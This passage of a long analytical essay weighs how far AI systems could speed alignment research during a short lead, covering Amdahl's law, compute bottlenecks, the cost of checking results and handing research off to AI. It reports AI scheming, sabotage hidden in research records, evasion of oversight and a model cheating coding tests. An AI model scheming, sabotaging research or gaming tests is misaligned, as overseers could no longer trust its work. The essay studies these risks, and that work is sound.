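That still assumes that a token from an AI system is worth a token of human thought. On the software tasks, GPT-5 needed 28 to 280 tokens for each second of human work. If one copy had to produce all of them in sequence at 30 to 60 tokens a second, it would work at between a tenth of human speed and twice human speed. The product would then be about 3 to 130. Splitting a task among several copies could speed it up, as Finnveden assumes, but only if the task divides neatly.

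The meaning of "tenfold" therefore matters a great deal for a leader with 100 alignment researchers and a six-month lead. If the leader adds enough AI systems to have 1,000 equally good researchers working at human speed, a λ of 0.5 to 0.65 gives 19 to 27 months of progress instead of 60, and limited compute for experiments would reduce that further. To get the full 60 months by adding researchers alone, the leader would need 3,500 to 10,000 of them. No more than 100 AI researchers could also achieve this if each matched a person in quality, thought about three and a half times as fast, and worked around the clock.

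## Steps that more researchers cannot shorten

The formula for adding workers, n^λ, leaves out the time researchers spend waiting for experiments. If part of the research takes as long as ever, that part soon determines how long the whole takes.

### Amdahl's law

Gene Amdahl, a computer architect, made this point in 1967 about computers with several processors. The rule that carries his name is

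speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

where p is the share of the original working time that AI speeds up, s is the factor by which AI speeds up that share, and 1 − p is the share that takes as long as before.

Suppose AI speeds up 90% of alignment research fiftyfold and the other 10% not at all. In a project that used to take ten months, nine of the months shrink to about five and a half days in total, and the tenth doesn't change. The project now takes 1.18 months, about 8.5 times as fast as before, so a six-month lead yields about 4.2 years of progress. Even if AI did the 90% instantly, the project would go only ten times as fast. If the tenfold speedup in the running example applies to only 90% of the work, research as a whole goes 5.3 times as fast, and six months yield 32 months of progress instead of 60.

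*Could We Automate AI Alignment Research?* applies the law to Jan Leike's hope that automated researchers could do thousands of years' worth of work every week. Doing a thousand years of work in a week is a speedup of 52,000. To reach it, AI would have to do about 99.998% of the work instantly.

The law holds only while the mix of tasks stays the same. A team whose coding now takes almost no time might write more code to run fewer slow experiments. The share of tasks that AI can do may also grow. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models two effects of better technology: it yields more AI labour from the same compute, and it shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do. A leader that stops making its systems more capable gives up much of the second effect. In the example, raising the speedup on AI's tasks (s) from 50 to 500 lifts the overall speedup only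 from 8.5 to 9.8, while raising the share of tasks AI can do (p) from 90% to 95% lifts it to 14.5. So a leader that pauses a little too early could lose more than it would gain by running its AI researchers ten times as fast.

### Training runs, experiments and decisions

A training run for a leading model can take three months or more, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). If the leading company had to train a full-sized model to find out whether leaving certain documents out of the training data makes a model more honest, it could do two such runs in a row in six months. Extra researchers could help plan the runs, and with enough chips the company could do several side by side, but it would have only one chance to learn from a result and try again.

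AI could shorten training runs by making training more efficient. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, falls by two-thirds each year. If AI researchers compressed a year of that progress into a few weeks, a three-month run might take one month. But the same method would also train a more capable model in the full three months, so developing it is capabilities research, and a follower that obtained it would catch up sooner. Chan and colleagues mention that developers could also avoid long runs by continuing to improve one model after its main training. That suits alignment research fairly well, since much of it consists of changing or testing an existing model. In one Anthropic experiment with AI researchers, the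 training runs took about 30 minutes, so more than 8,000 could be run one after another in six months.

Some experiments have to wait for a model to exist. In a discussion of *a note about differential technological development*, one commenter gave an example from interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. Researchers could make little sense of what small image networks had learned from handwritten digits, but they could mostly understand the features in larger networks trained on photographs. They would not have learned this by studying the small networks for longer. A pause helps by giving the company months to study its newest model, but the research is meant for the model that comes after the pause, which doesn't exist yet.

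AI researchers could build stand-ins, such as smaller models with a deliberately planted flaw, and extrapolate from them. Chan and colleagues note that extrapolation from very small models already works for some purposes, citing studies that forecast how well a larger model will predict text. It is much less clear whether anyone can forecast a larger model's tendency to deceive in the same way.

Choosing experiments better also saves time. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures this by having the AI system under test design experiments and interpret the results, while a second system, the same in every run, writes the code. The experiments run one at a time on a single H100, with limits of 40 hours of chip time and 120 hours of elapsed time. Twenty-four human experts also did the tasks under the same limits. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient with chip time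 as the best expert on each task (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37).

This saving is in serial time, so a company could not get the same effect by buying a second chip. Jaffe and Sherburn explain that extra time lets a researcher use the results of one experiment to plan the next, whereas extra chips only let more experiments run in parallel. If the slow 10% in the example consisted entirely of experiments like these, making it 2.3 times as fast would raise the overall speedup from 8.5 to about 16 (9.5 to 24 across the confidence interval). However, there were only eight tasks, and Jaffe and Sherburn chose ones with quick feedback and easily verified results. The tasks cover several kinds of AI research, including making models resist adversarial prompts, which is closer to alignment than most of the others.

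Nobody seems to have published figures on how much of their time alignment researchers spend waiting for experiments. Chan and colleagues say direct evidence is missing even for AI research as a whole, and suggest that governments consider making companies report it. The 10% in the example is therefore only an illustration. A group that mostly tests finished models might wait very little, while a group that studies how training data shapes a model's aims might wait most of the time.

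Research has to wait while people check results, choose priorities, approve risky experiments and decide when the pause should end. If a decision takes a week, an AI researcher thinking 50 times as fast as a person could do almost a year's thinking in the meantime. AI systems can prepare the options and do other work while they wait, but letting them make the decisions would save the most time. A leader could do this whenever it liked, but it would give up some control. In Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, Greenblatt expects that people could at first make the strategic choices that AI systems are not yet good enough to make, but that human labour could quickly become too slow to compete.

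### Compute and labour

Compute limits research differently, because a company can sometimes use thought in its place. Researchers with plenty of time can design a cleverer experiment, try an idea on a small model first, or stop a hopeless run early. Economists call two inputs substitutes if plenty of one can largely make up for a shortage of the other, and complements if it cannot. They often describe the relation with this formula:

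F = [γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

F is the resulting research effort, K is compute for experiments, L is labour, and γ is the weight of compute, between zero and one. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input replaces the other. The inputs are substitutes when σ is above 1 and complements when it is below 1. When σ is 1, the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1−γ), the same form as Redwood Research's formula, which uses the exponents 0.45 and 0.55.

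If σ is below 1 and K stays fixed, no amount of labour can multiply the speed of research by more than γ^(1/ρ). Amdahl's law is the case where σ is 0.5 and γ is the share of the work that AI doesn't speed up.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu estimated σ from what AI companies bought. If companies buy far more compute per employee when compute gets cheaper relative to wages, compute and labour are probably substitutes. Using 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, they estimated σ at 2.58, which makes the two strong substitutes.

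They then tried a second version, whose input is the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models. This gave an estimate of −0.10. Negative values are impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra labour achieves nothing without more experiments.

The two results differ because they use different measures of the input's price, which moved in opposite directions. Relative to wages, a unit of compute became much cheaper, while a near-frontier experiment became more expensive because the largest models grew so quickly. Companies spent a growing share of their budgets on compute throughout. That suggests compute and labor are substitutes if the input was getting cheaper, and complements if it was getting more expensive.

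The data are not good enough to show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute, so they set it at a third of training compute for every company and every year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate for OpenAI in the same year that puts 90% of research and development compute into experiments and 10% into final training runs. The ratio of research to training compute is therefore one to three in the first case and nine to one in the second. The two sources may define research and training differently, but a 27-fold gap in a central input is a serious problem. Whitfill and Wu also co-wrote the newer paper, which describes their earlier findings as inconclusive and calls for better data from companies.

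Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) starts from estimates of ρ in other industries, which range from −1.2 to −0.15. One estimate for American manufacturing corresponds to about −0.4, which would cap AI research at about six times its present speed no matter how many AI researchers were added. Forethought finds a cap that low implausible and puts ρ for AI research between −0.2 and 0. The industrial estimates come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied by only about a factor of two, and they reflect the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster. A good objection to Whitfill and Wu's second version is that the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run fell considerably over the past ten years, yet progress in algorithms did not slow down.

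The table applies these values to the running example, assuming the leader has no more compute than before. It weights compute and labour equally, as Forethought does.

| σ | Where the value comes from | Six months with 10 times the labour | Six months with 1,000 times the labour | Highest possible speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Whitfill and Wu, near-frontier experiments | 6 months | 6 months | 1 |
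| 0.5 | Low end for other industries | 11 months | 12 months | 2 |
| 0.7 | American manufacturing | 15 months | 29 months | about 6 |
| 0.83 | Lower end of Forethought's range | 17 months | 5 years | 32 |
| 1 | Upper end of Forethought's range | 19 months | 16 years | none |
| 2.58 | Whitfill and Wu, raw compute | 28 months | 165 years | none |

With ten times the labour, every row falls short of half the 60 months in the running example. The dispute over σ changes the result by a year or two at that scale, and by more than 160 years with a thousand times the labour. Estimates of how many AI researchers chips could support reach hundreds of times the size of a human team, so a leader relying on those estimates is also relying on a high σ.

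A pause would relieve some of the shortage. In Whitfill and Wu's second version, compute is scarce because each new generation of models increases the compute needed for a near-frontier experiment. If the leader stops building larger models, that requirement stops rising. A pause would also free chips for safety research. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) describes a scenario in which a company puts half of its compute into capabilities research and 5% into safety research. Moving the capabilities share to safety would give safety research 11 times the compute. The paper assumes that quadrupling compute doubles the speed of capabilities research. If safety research responded in the same way, the transfer alone would make it about 3.3 times as fast. These inputs are all assumptions, but they suggest that what the leader does with its capabilities compute matters about as much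 as the exact value of σ, at least while the AI workforce is small.

### Ideas that build on one another

Even with plenty of compute, there may be a limit to how many researchers can work usefully at the same time. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that today's tools set such a limit. He objects to formulas like n^λ because they let research go arbitrarily fast if enough people join. In his example, no number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find improvements, install them and test them, and then do it again.

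A ceiling on how many researchers can work usefully at once would sharply cut the largest estimates. If only 1,000 of the 46,000 AI researchers in the corrected version of Finnveden's estimate could do useful work, each month of lead would yield four to six years of a 100-person team's progress instead of 27 to 67. The 1,000 figure is arbitrary, and Trammell expects AI researchers to coordinate better than people do. New copies can start with everything their colleagues know, and they can share code and results without years of training. But present systems also share blind spots, and Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

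Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, thinks the most important part of alignment research is serial in this way. In *a note about differential technological development* he imagines that aligning a very capable AI takes 1,000 person-years. People can do 900 of them in parallel, in pieces of five years each. The other 100 are four pieces that each take 25 years, however many people help. If dangerous AI were 26 years away, work that completed all 900 parallel years but brought it two years closer could be a disaster, because it would leave only 24 years for the pieces that take 25.

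A six-month lead at tenfold speed gives each AI researcher five years of work. In Soares's model, 180 of them would finish all of the parallel research in that time. Four more would get a fifth of the way through the serial research, and adding another thousand would not speed it up.

He expects long stretches of serial work because of the history of mathematics and physics. Fields often develop around concepts that are slightly wrong, and it may take a new generation, trained in the old concepts but not attached to them, to find better ones. He thinks alignment could need several rounds of this. By contrast, observing how models behave is some of the easiest work to split among many people at once.

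In the replies, one commenter pointed out that all of Soares's examples are theoretical, and that engineering is much easier to divide up, as the pace of technology in wartime suggests. A defender answered that alignment is not yet engineering, because nobody knows even in principle what a solution would involve, but that many engineers could help once somebody does. Another commenter doubted that a full theory is necessary. Rougher practical methods might be good enough to align systems at about human level, and those systems could help extend the methods to the next systems before anyone built them. The proposal to use a lead for automated alignment research depends on something like this last view being true.

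Greenblatt is more favourable to the proposal. He expects extra thought to be worth more, relative to extra compute, in making AI systems good enough to trust than in capabilities research. If so, a shortage of chips would slow alignment less than capabilities research, and AI labour, which becomes abundant faster than compute, would help alignment more. Soares also thinks thought is the scarce input, but he and Greenblatt disagree about whether the thinking can be done in a few months.

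For serial work, the speed of AI researchers matters more than their number. An AI researcher that thinks 50 times as fast as a person does 25 years of thinking in six months, enough for one of Soares's serial pieces. Greenblatt says that AI systems as able as top human experts might run more than 30 times as fast as people, which would give 15 years or more. At the speeds Epoch AI found in May, six months would give only about two to three and a half years, assuming one AI token equals one token of human thought, or three times that if the AI researchers also work nights and weekends. Soares's argument is therefore strong against a plan that relies on tens of thousands of copies at roughly today's speed, but weaker against one that relies on a few very fast copies.

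Fast thinking may not be enough if progress depends on abandoning old concepts. AI researchers trained on the existing literature would start with its mistakes, and a thousand copies would share them. A company could train some of them without that literature, which would be quicker than waiting for a new generation of researchers, but it would need a training run and some way of recognising a better concept.

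There is little evidence on any of this. Trammell says that researchers have barely studied how far research can be divided up, and he proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem for a fixed time to see when extra agents stop helping. He suggests the problem of training a small language model more efficiently, where progress can be measured numerically. A leader could learn a good deal from this experiment about empirical alignment research, but not much about the conceptual work that worries Soares.

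## Whether checking alignment research is quicker than doing it

If people check every result before relying on it, their time limits how much AI can speed up the research:

speedup ≤ human time to produce a result / human time to check it

Suppose a result takes a skilled person 40 hours to produce and eight hours to check. In a 40-hour week, a team of 100 could produce 100 results or check 500 that AI systems had produced. The speedup is at most fivefold, even if the AI systems work instantly. In the running example, six months would yield 30 months of progress instead of 60. For a tenfold speedup, the team would have to check each result in four hours.

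People also have to check the results that turn out to be wrong. If half of the AI systems' results are wrong, the team spends 16 hours checking for each one it can use, and the limit drops to 2.5. These estimates are slightly too low because people check one another's work too. If a colleague would have spent eight hours checking each human result, that result would have taken the team 48 hours in total, and both limits rise by a fifth. All these hours are invented, and there are few measurements of real checking times.

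Checking only a random half of the results would raise the limit from five to ten, and checking a quarter would raise it to 20. The team could use the sample to estimate how often the AI researchers make mistakes that people can spot, but it couldn't tell which of the unchecked results are wrong. If one result in ten is wrong and the team catches every error in the quarter it checks, each result has a 7.5% chance of containing an undetected error. If a decision to build a more capable system depends on ten such results, and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one has an undetected error is about 54%.

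The team could check those ten results in full in only 80 hours. But they probably build on earlier results, which build on others. An AI system sabotaging the research could also put its errors where people were least likely to look.

With enough AI researchers, people could check only a tiny sample of the work. In the corrected version of Finnveden's estimate, the AIs do 690,000 researcher-months of work in each month of lead. A hundred people who check work five times as fast as they produce it could get through 500 researcher-months of it in that time, or about one in every 1,400. Most of the work is of no use to the leader unless it trusts what hasn't been checked.

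### Why checking might be easier

Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team, argued in 2022 in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* that checking work is generally easier than doing it. He pointed out that comparing two smartphones is much easier than building a better one, that spectators can tell who is winning a match they couldn't play in themselves, and that employers can judge their staff without redoing their work. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* adds the examples of sudoku, which is easier to check than to solve, and websites like Instagram, which take a team of engineers years to write but anyone can quickly try out.

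Leike's most relevant example is NeurIPS, a large AI conference. He estimates that writing a paper takes more than 1,000 hours, while reviewing it takes 12 (four reviews of three hours each). Yet separate committees agreed 77% of the time on whether to accept a paper. If 12 hours were enough to decide whether to rely on a piece of alignment research, the limit on the speedup would be more than 80-fold, and a six-month lead could produce 40 years' worth of progress.

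The 77% agreement is less impressive than it sounds, because two committees that each accepted a random quarter of the papers would agree 62.5% of the time. The committees were also deciding what to publish, and a company needs a much higher standard to decide whether its next system will try to take control. Leike himself leaves open whether NeurIPS papers advance knowledge.

Leike also lists exceptions to the rule that checking work is easier than doing it. Buyers of nutritional supplements can't tell whether the pills contain what the label claims, because that takes a laboratory. Signing your name is easier than verifying that a signature is yours. If code is too risky to run before someone has reviewed it, rewriting it from scratch may be quicker than finding a hidden flaw. But in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike still claims that evaluation is easier for academic research, including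 alignment research. He thinks that if it weren't, human researchers would have a problem too, because someone who solved alignment could not convince anyone else that the solution worked.

### Why it might not be

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, thinks the intuition that checking is easier than doing comes from a biased set of examples. *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* traces it to NP, which is roughly the class of computational problems whose solutions are easy to check. Outside NP, solutions aren't guaranteed to be easy to check. For example, a user can quickly see that a website works but would struggle to show that it has no security holes.

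In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth traces most of his disagreement with Paul Christiano, who helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, to this question. If checking is generally easy, people can safely delegate all sorts of work, including alignment. The two argued about it in *A minimal viable product for alignment*, a discussion of another of Leike's posts.

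Wentworth objects that selecting proposals that look good to a reviewer also selects proposals that fool the reviewer. He argues that of all the possible ten-page documents that look like good alignment proposals, exponentially fewer are actually good, because those must also meet a further, complicated condition. Another participant illustrated this with made-up numbers, supposing that 2^200 documents look promising and 2^100 of those are correct. A random pick from the promising ones would almost certainly be wrong, and choosing the most convincing would not help.

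Christiano replied that the same counting argument would apply equally to human research, since most of what a person could write that looks good is also bad. He also found it obviously wrong that the argument gives the same answer for every reviewer who isn't almost perfect. He accepts that fooling people is easier than doing good work when the evaluation is short. In a long evaluation, with well-informed critics pointing out holes, he expects doing good work to quickly become easier than fooling people, depending on the kind of work.

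Wentworth answered that people know how they arrived at their own proposals and can show their reasoning to colleagues. An AI system may reason so differently from a person that inventing a plausible human line of reasoning is easier for it than actually following one.

Christiano seems right that counting documents does little to predict which ones a given system will write. That depends on its training, and a system trained to imitate good researchers would be under less pressure to fool anyone than one trained to win approval. But his reply requires long evaluations with expert critics, which are hard to fit into a six-month lead and lower the limit on the speedup.

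In a second exchange, about cryptography, one participant guessed that designing AES, a widely used cipher, took perhaps a tenth of the effort that went into learning to recognise a good cipher, which included discovering the attacks it must withstand. Nobody has yet proved AES secure. Christiano maintained that recognising a good cipher or a good attack is still easier than inventing one. Both claims can be true, because each further check takes little effort once a field knows what to look for. If alignment researchers don't yet know what to look for, finding out will use up some of the lead. Christiano gives this as one reason for people to keep doing alignment research themselves before AI takes over most of it.

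Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is more pessimistic. *Can we safely automate alignment research* quotes his remark that people in the effective altruism movement have argued for ten years over whether to believe him or Christiano, and still can't settle it, even though both are honest and human. He expects people to do worse at checking the work of "aliens who are possibly lying".

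Yudkowsky and Christiano disagree about questions that nobody has yet been able to test. Their dispute is therefore good evidence about how hard it is to check the broad judgements a leader would have to make before ending a pause, but poor evidence about how hard it is to check ordinary experiments. Christiano places alignment between mathematics, where checking is far easier than discovery, and fields that rest on complicated judgement. Wentworth says checking is easy when researchers have precisely defined what they are looking for, and that alignment researchers mostly haven't.

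### Experiment, proof and argument

Carlsmith sorts research by how people can evaluate it. They can test empirical work by experiment. For example, when researchers found that training a model on insecure code made it misbehave well beyond coding, others could repeat the training and test explanations of the result. People can check formal work step by step, like a mathematical proof. Everything else is conceptual work, such as an overall strategy or an account of how a future system might go wrong.

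The categories depend on how the work is checked, not on how hard the thinking was. Relativity was a major conceptual advance, but it made predictions that people could test, so Carlsmith would not call it conceptual research. A piece of work can also belong to more than one category. For example, someone may prove a theorem about honest AI but have only an informal argument that the theorem uses the right definition of honesty.

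Carlsmith proposes automating the empirical and formal work first, then using a great deal of it to find out how far people can trust AI systems with the conceptual work. He suggests several kinds of experiment:

- Keep recent results in string theory out of an AI system's training data, then see whether physicists from other fields can use the system to reproduce them.
- Plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and test which kinds of AI help allow people to find them.
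- Train a system on physics problems of one difficulty, see how well it does on somewhat harder ones that people can still mark, and use the pattern to predict how it will do on problems they can't mark.

AI researchers could run and refine thousands of such experiments. They could also study models' inner workings to learn whether the models are really trying to answer a question well. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that building a trustworthy automated researcher requires no major conceptual advance that people can't test, though he expects safe superintelligence to require such advances later.

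The proposal can work only if methods that succeed where people know the answer also succeed where they don't. Early evidence is discouraging. In *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) built datasets around three realistic difficulties in steering models on tasks beyond human supervision. They tested existing techniques and new combinations of them. One existing technique was to train on easy problems, hoping for good results on hard ones. The combinations sometimes did better, but no technique reliably did well on all three difficulties.

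*Three types of automated alignment work* (Cotton-Barratt, 2026) divides the field differently. Empirical research means designing and running experiments once someone has decided what to aim for. Conceptual research includes deciding what to aim for and how to measure it. Direct alignment work means engineering a particular system to be more aligned, for example by having AI systems search its training data for material that might teach it bad habits.

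Designing benchmarks is often the hardest part of empirical research, but Cotton-Barratt classes it as conceptual research. With a good benchmark, people may need only minutes to check an empirical result, and AI could speed up empirical work enormously. But people still have to decide whether the benchmark measures the right thing, and an error there affects every result scored on it. Cotton-Barratt thinks developers might even be better at aligning systems than at measuring whether they are aligned. In that case, optimising for their best measure could produce worse systems than following their best guess about how to train them.

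Cotton-Barratt expects automated empirical research to arrive largely by default, because it needs much the same abilities as capabilities research. If so, a leader would gain most by preparing better measurements before its pause, so that the AI researchers have something worth optimising.

### Errors that people approve

Slow checking uses up the lead, but checking that misses errors could lead a company to build a dangerous system while confident that it is safe. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that this could happen even if the AIs doing the research are not scheming (covertly working against their developers).

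Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute imagine a chain of systems in which each generation helps people assess the next. At every step, people need a well-founded estimate of how likely the next system is to be scheming. Researchers can't safely test a dangerous system by giving it a real chance to take over, so they have to study substitutes, such as honesty tests or weaker models. It is especially hard to check their judgments about how much these substitutes reveal and how to combine the evidence.

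Combining evidence from several papers is difficult because the papers may share the same errors. Suppose ten papers each have a 20% chance of clearing a system that is scheming. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten clear it is about one in ten million. But if all ten rely on the same theory of how AI systems behave, and there is a 10% chance that the theory is wrong in a way that would make every paper reassuring, the chance is at least 10%. A reviewer who checked each paper carefully, found no mistakes, and assumed the errors were independent could therefore underestimate the risk by a factor of about a million.

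Human research has these problems too, but Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons to expect them to be worse in research done by AI. Training on human approval removes the errors that people notice and leaves those they don't. AI systems also make mistakes that a reviewer wouldn't think to look for, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals to the model that it is being tested. They produce so much work that reviewers may hurry. And copies of one model are likely to make the same mistakes.

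In most sciences, later work exposes such errors. Physicists believed for decades that light travelled through a medium called the aether, until experiments and a better theory led them to abandon the idea. In alignment, an error might only be discovered once people are already using a misaligned system.

This argument concerns what could happen, and nobody has measured how often such errors would get past reviewers. The failures it cites in existing models are fairly easy to catch. For example, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests on impossible coding tasks 45% of the time. The argument is persuasive for overall judgements of safety, but weaker for the many smaller results that people can test again in another way. It also makes the bound look optimistic, since the eight hours in the example are wasted if the reviewer approves the result for the wrong reasons.

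### AI reviewers

AI systems could do some of the checking too. Suppose half of 100 results are wrong, and an AI reviewer discards 40 of the 50 bad ones before people see them. The team then checks 60 results to get 50 good ones, so each good result takes 9.6 hours of checking instead of 16, and the limit on the speedup rises from 2.5 to 4.2. If the reviewer also points people to the doubtful steps, and they need four hours per result instead of eight, the limit rises to 8.3. The AI reviewer can be strict, because discarding a good result wastes only the computation that produced it.

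Some evidence suggests that this kind of help works. Leike reports that people found 50% more flaws when a model wrote critiques for them, even though the model was not superhuman. However, the task wasn't hard for people, and finding more flaws doesn't necessarily mean finding them faster.

Other forms of scalable oversight split a hard judgement into easier ones. In a debate, for instance, two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a person may have to settle only the one step on which they disagree. Carlsmith doubts that this can work for arbitrarily hard judgements. He suspects that breaking new string theory research into small questions wouldn't much help a crowd of untrained online workers judge it. But his goal only requires the AI researchers to match top human experts.

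Bowkis and colleagues see two gaps in the existing methods. Some of the smaller questions will still need judgement, such as how far the results of an experiment on a deliberately misaligned model apply to a real one. The methods also offer no good way to combine the answers when their uncertainties are correlated.

A reviewer may also miss the same errors as the author. If one reviewer misses 10% of errors, two with independent weaknesses will both miss only 1%, but two copies of the same model may still miss nearly 10%. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.8 both proposed the training methods and reviewed the code for them. As reviewer, it checked only that the code followed a few rules, such as not using test data, and matched a short paper written before anyone saw the result. A shared blind spot matters less for these checks than it would for judging whether a benchmark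 measures honesty.

People also had to choose and validate the benchmarks in that experiment. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), the paper version of the study, adds that someone has to adapt the benchmarks to each model as the tasks become too easy for more capable models. It also says the results may not carry over to open-ended research that is hard to supervise.

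A leader could use reviewers from a different family of models, although models trained on much the same text may still share some errors. Bowkis and colleagues suggest a way to give people far less to check. An AI system would periodically replace a large body of research with a few new studies, designed to contain as much as possible of what it had learned. A second system would then read only those studies and try to predict the conclusions of the original work. But if the original work rested on a false assumption, the second system could predict its conclusions perfectly, and the test would miss the error.

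## Trusting the AI researchers instead of checking each result

If checking limits how fast research can go, the leader could stop checking. People already do this on a small scale whenever they accept an AI system's code without reading it. The most extreme version is handoff, where AI systems direct safety research and strategy and nobody checks each step. Some of the people who have planned most carefully for a short lead think the leader would eventually have to hand off research and strategy in this way.

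### Why a large speedup seems to require handoff

In the September 2026 argument, a leader has three months to do 25 to 125 years of research, which requires a speedup of 100 to 500 times. This is also an argument for handoff.

To check that work properly, people would have to read the research, monitor the AI systems' reasoning, learn new techniques and build new intuitions. The author thinks this is roughly as hard as doing the work. Debate and other forms of scalable oversight might allow a tenfold speedup, but not a hundredfold one. So either most of the work goes undone or people stop checking each step.

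With a tenfold speedup, three months would yield two and a half years of progress, which is at most a tenth of the work. If a result takes a person 40 hours to produce, a hundredfold speedup leaves 24 minutes to check it, and a 500-fold speedup leaves less than five minutes.

However, the workload is an assumption. The author admits that the 100–500 figure isn't based on anything and that the true ratio might be only ten, in which case people might be able to oversee the work. In the running example, a leader with six months and a tenfold speedup can do up to five years of work with people checking it. A larger workload requires more time or less checking.

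The tenfold limit on overseen work is also a guess, and it is a single figure for all kinds of work. Suppose 20 of the 25 years are experiments that people can oversee at a hundredfold speedup, and the other five are conceptual work that they can oversee at tenfold. The experiments take 2.4 months and the conceptual work takes six. Done one after the other, they take 8.4 months, which is too long for a six-month lead but fits within a year. The case for handoff therefore depends mostly on the conceptual work.

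The argument for handing alignment research to AI systems assumes they reason about as well as human experts. Weaker systems would go astray on long projects, and splitting conceptual problems into easier pieces wouldn't prevent this. In a discussion of *AI 2040 Plan A*, one of the scenario's authors agreed that making AI systems philosophically competent enough may be very difficult and may not happen by default.

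The argument also assumes a fixed deadline. Greenblatt, whose essays the argument draws on, would much rather get more time. His February 2026 essay for Redwood Research, *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, recommends a hurried handoff only for a leader that can't delay the deadline.

### What the AI systems would have to do

In Greenblatt's proposal, the AI systems would do almost all the work of developing more capable and better-aligned successors. They would also deal with outside dangers, such as a rival's misaligned system or terrorists misusing AI, and decide when to advance capabilities and when to wait. They would remain corrigible, meaning they would obey and be honest with some group of people, who could change their instructions or shut them down.

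Thousands to hundreds of thousands of AI copies might do alignment research for months at perhaps 50 times human speed. That could amount to a decade or two of thinking with little human contact, and their aims and judgement would have to stay sound throughout. Greenblatt wants their judgement to match that of top human experts in safety research. Those experts disagree strongly about AI risk, but he thinks the judgement of any of several well-known ones would probably be good enough. Mistakes within the range of those experts' disagreements might make the work about five times slower without making it fail.

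Greenblatt would hand off to systems only slightly more capable than the weakest that can do all this. More capable systems are more likely to scheme undetected, are harder to oversee in training, and would do more damage if stolen. He doesn't think the leader would lose much by choosing weaker ones. If people need at least a few months to prepare a safe handoff, it makes little difference whether the systems then work 20 or 500 times as fast. The systems could also decide for themselves whether to build something more capable, with far more time to think than people have.

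But there may be no system that is good enough to trust with all this and not yet dangerously superhuman. Research on unfamiliar problems may require learning from very little data, as the best human experts do. A system that learned this efficiently could also train on far more data than a person sees in a lifetime, and might quickly become superhuman. Greenblatt guesses that handoff doesn't require this ability, but he isn't confident, and he says the possibility that it does makes the plan look substantially less attractive.

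The first AI systems wouldn't have to be perfect. Greenblatt hopes for a "Basin of Good Deference", in which AI systems are good enough to build successors that are more aligned, wiser and more competent. Errors would then shrink with each generation. He is fairly confident that something like this exists, and is more worried that it will be hard to reach.

Keeping successors aligned takes extra work, which Greenblatt describes as a tax on capabilities research. At a tax of 100%, the AI systems put as much effort into alignment and judgement as into capabilities. If they could reach a level at which rivals were no longer a threat in one month of pure capabilities research, a 100% tax would make that two months, and a 1,000% tax, which Greenblatt considers possible, would make it eleven. The company needs those extra months of lead when it hands off, unless its AI systems can extend its lead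 afterwards.

Greenblatt tentatively estimates that the AI systems would have an over 90% chance of managing the risks, given a good start and a small or moderate lead, such as one month. The company's overall chance is lower because it may not get a good start. If it had a 50% chance of a good start and would fail without one, its overall chance would be above 45%.

He also sets scheming aside for most of the essay, assuming that the company deals with it separately. The 90% figure therefore leaves out scheming, which he thinks would probably account for most of the remaining risk for a careful developer with months of lead.

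### Passing the buck

Joshua Clymer, whose advice to the hypothetical developer Magma came up earlier, calls handoff "passing the buck". He asks whether it is safer than keeping people in charge of oversight, not whether it is safe in absolute terms. People leak secrets, make mistakes and might collude with a misaligned system. Replacing them with AI systems could reduce the risk if the systems are at least as skilled and behave as well once in charge as they did in tests.

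Clymer expects human oversight to fade gradually. In his example, AI systems complete 10,000 four-hour research tasks a day, and people still have to approve the results. A team of 100 working eight-hour days could spend just under five minutes on each task, which is too little to tell whether the systems were making up safety results.

He also does the same multiplication as in the running example, which he calls naive, and finds that AI systems running at more than ten times human speed might do work comparable to five years of human research in six months. But those six months come after people have passed the buck to the AI systems, so a leader that wants people to check the work can't assume his figure applies.

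Clymer suggests several grounds for trusting the AI systems, preferably in combination. They might have behaved well in tests and shown no sign of faking it. They might have incentives to behave, as employees do. Or they might watch one another so closely that none could misbehave without the others' cooperation. He compares this to a dictatorship that survives for years because the people who hate the dictator can't coordinate, though he notes that copies of an AI system may find it easier than people do to predict one another's actions.

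Clymer's most useful suggestion for a short lead is to have AI systems, while people still control them, do several years' worth of research on whether to hand off at all. People would read samples of the records. If they kept finding work as good as their own, they could conclude that more human research would change little. This would fail if the AI systems had hidden sabotage in the records people didn't read, so Clymer would have the company plant some sabotage itself and see whether its monitoring finds it.

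### Trust and decisions

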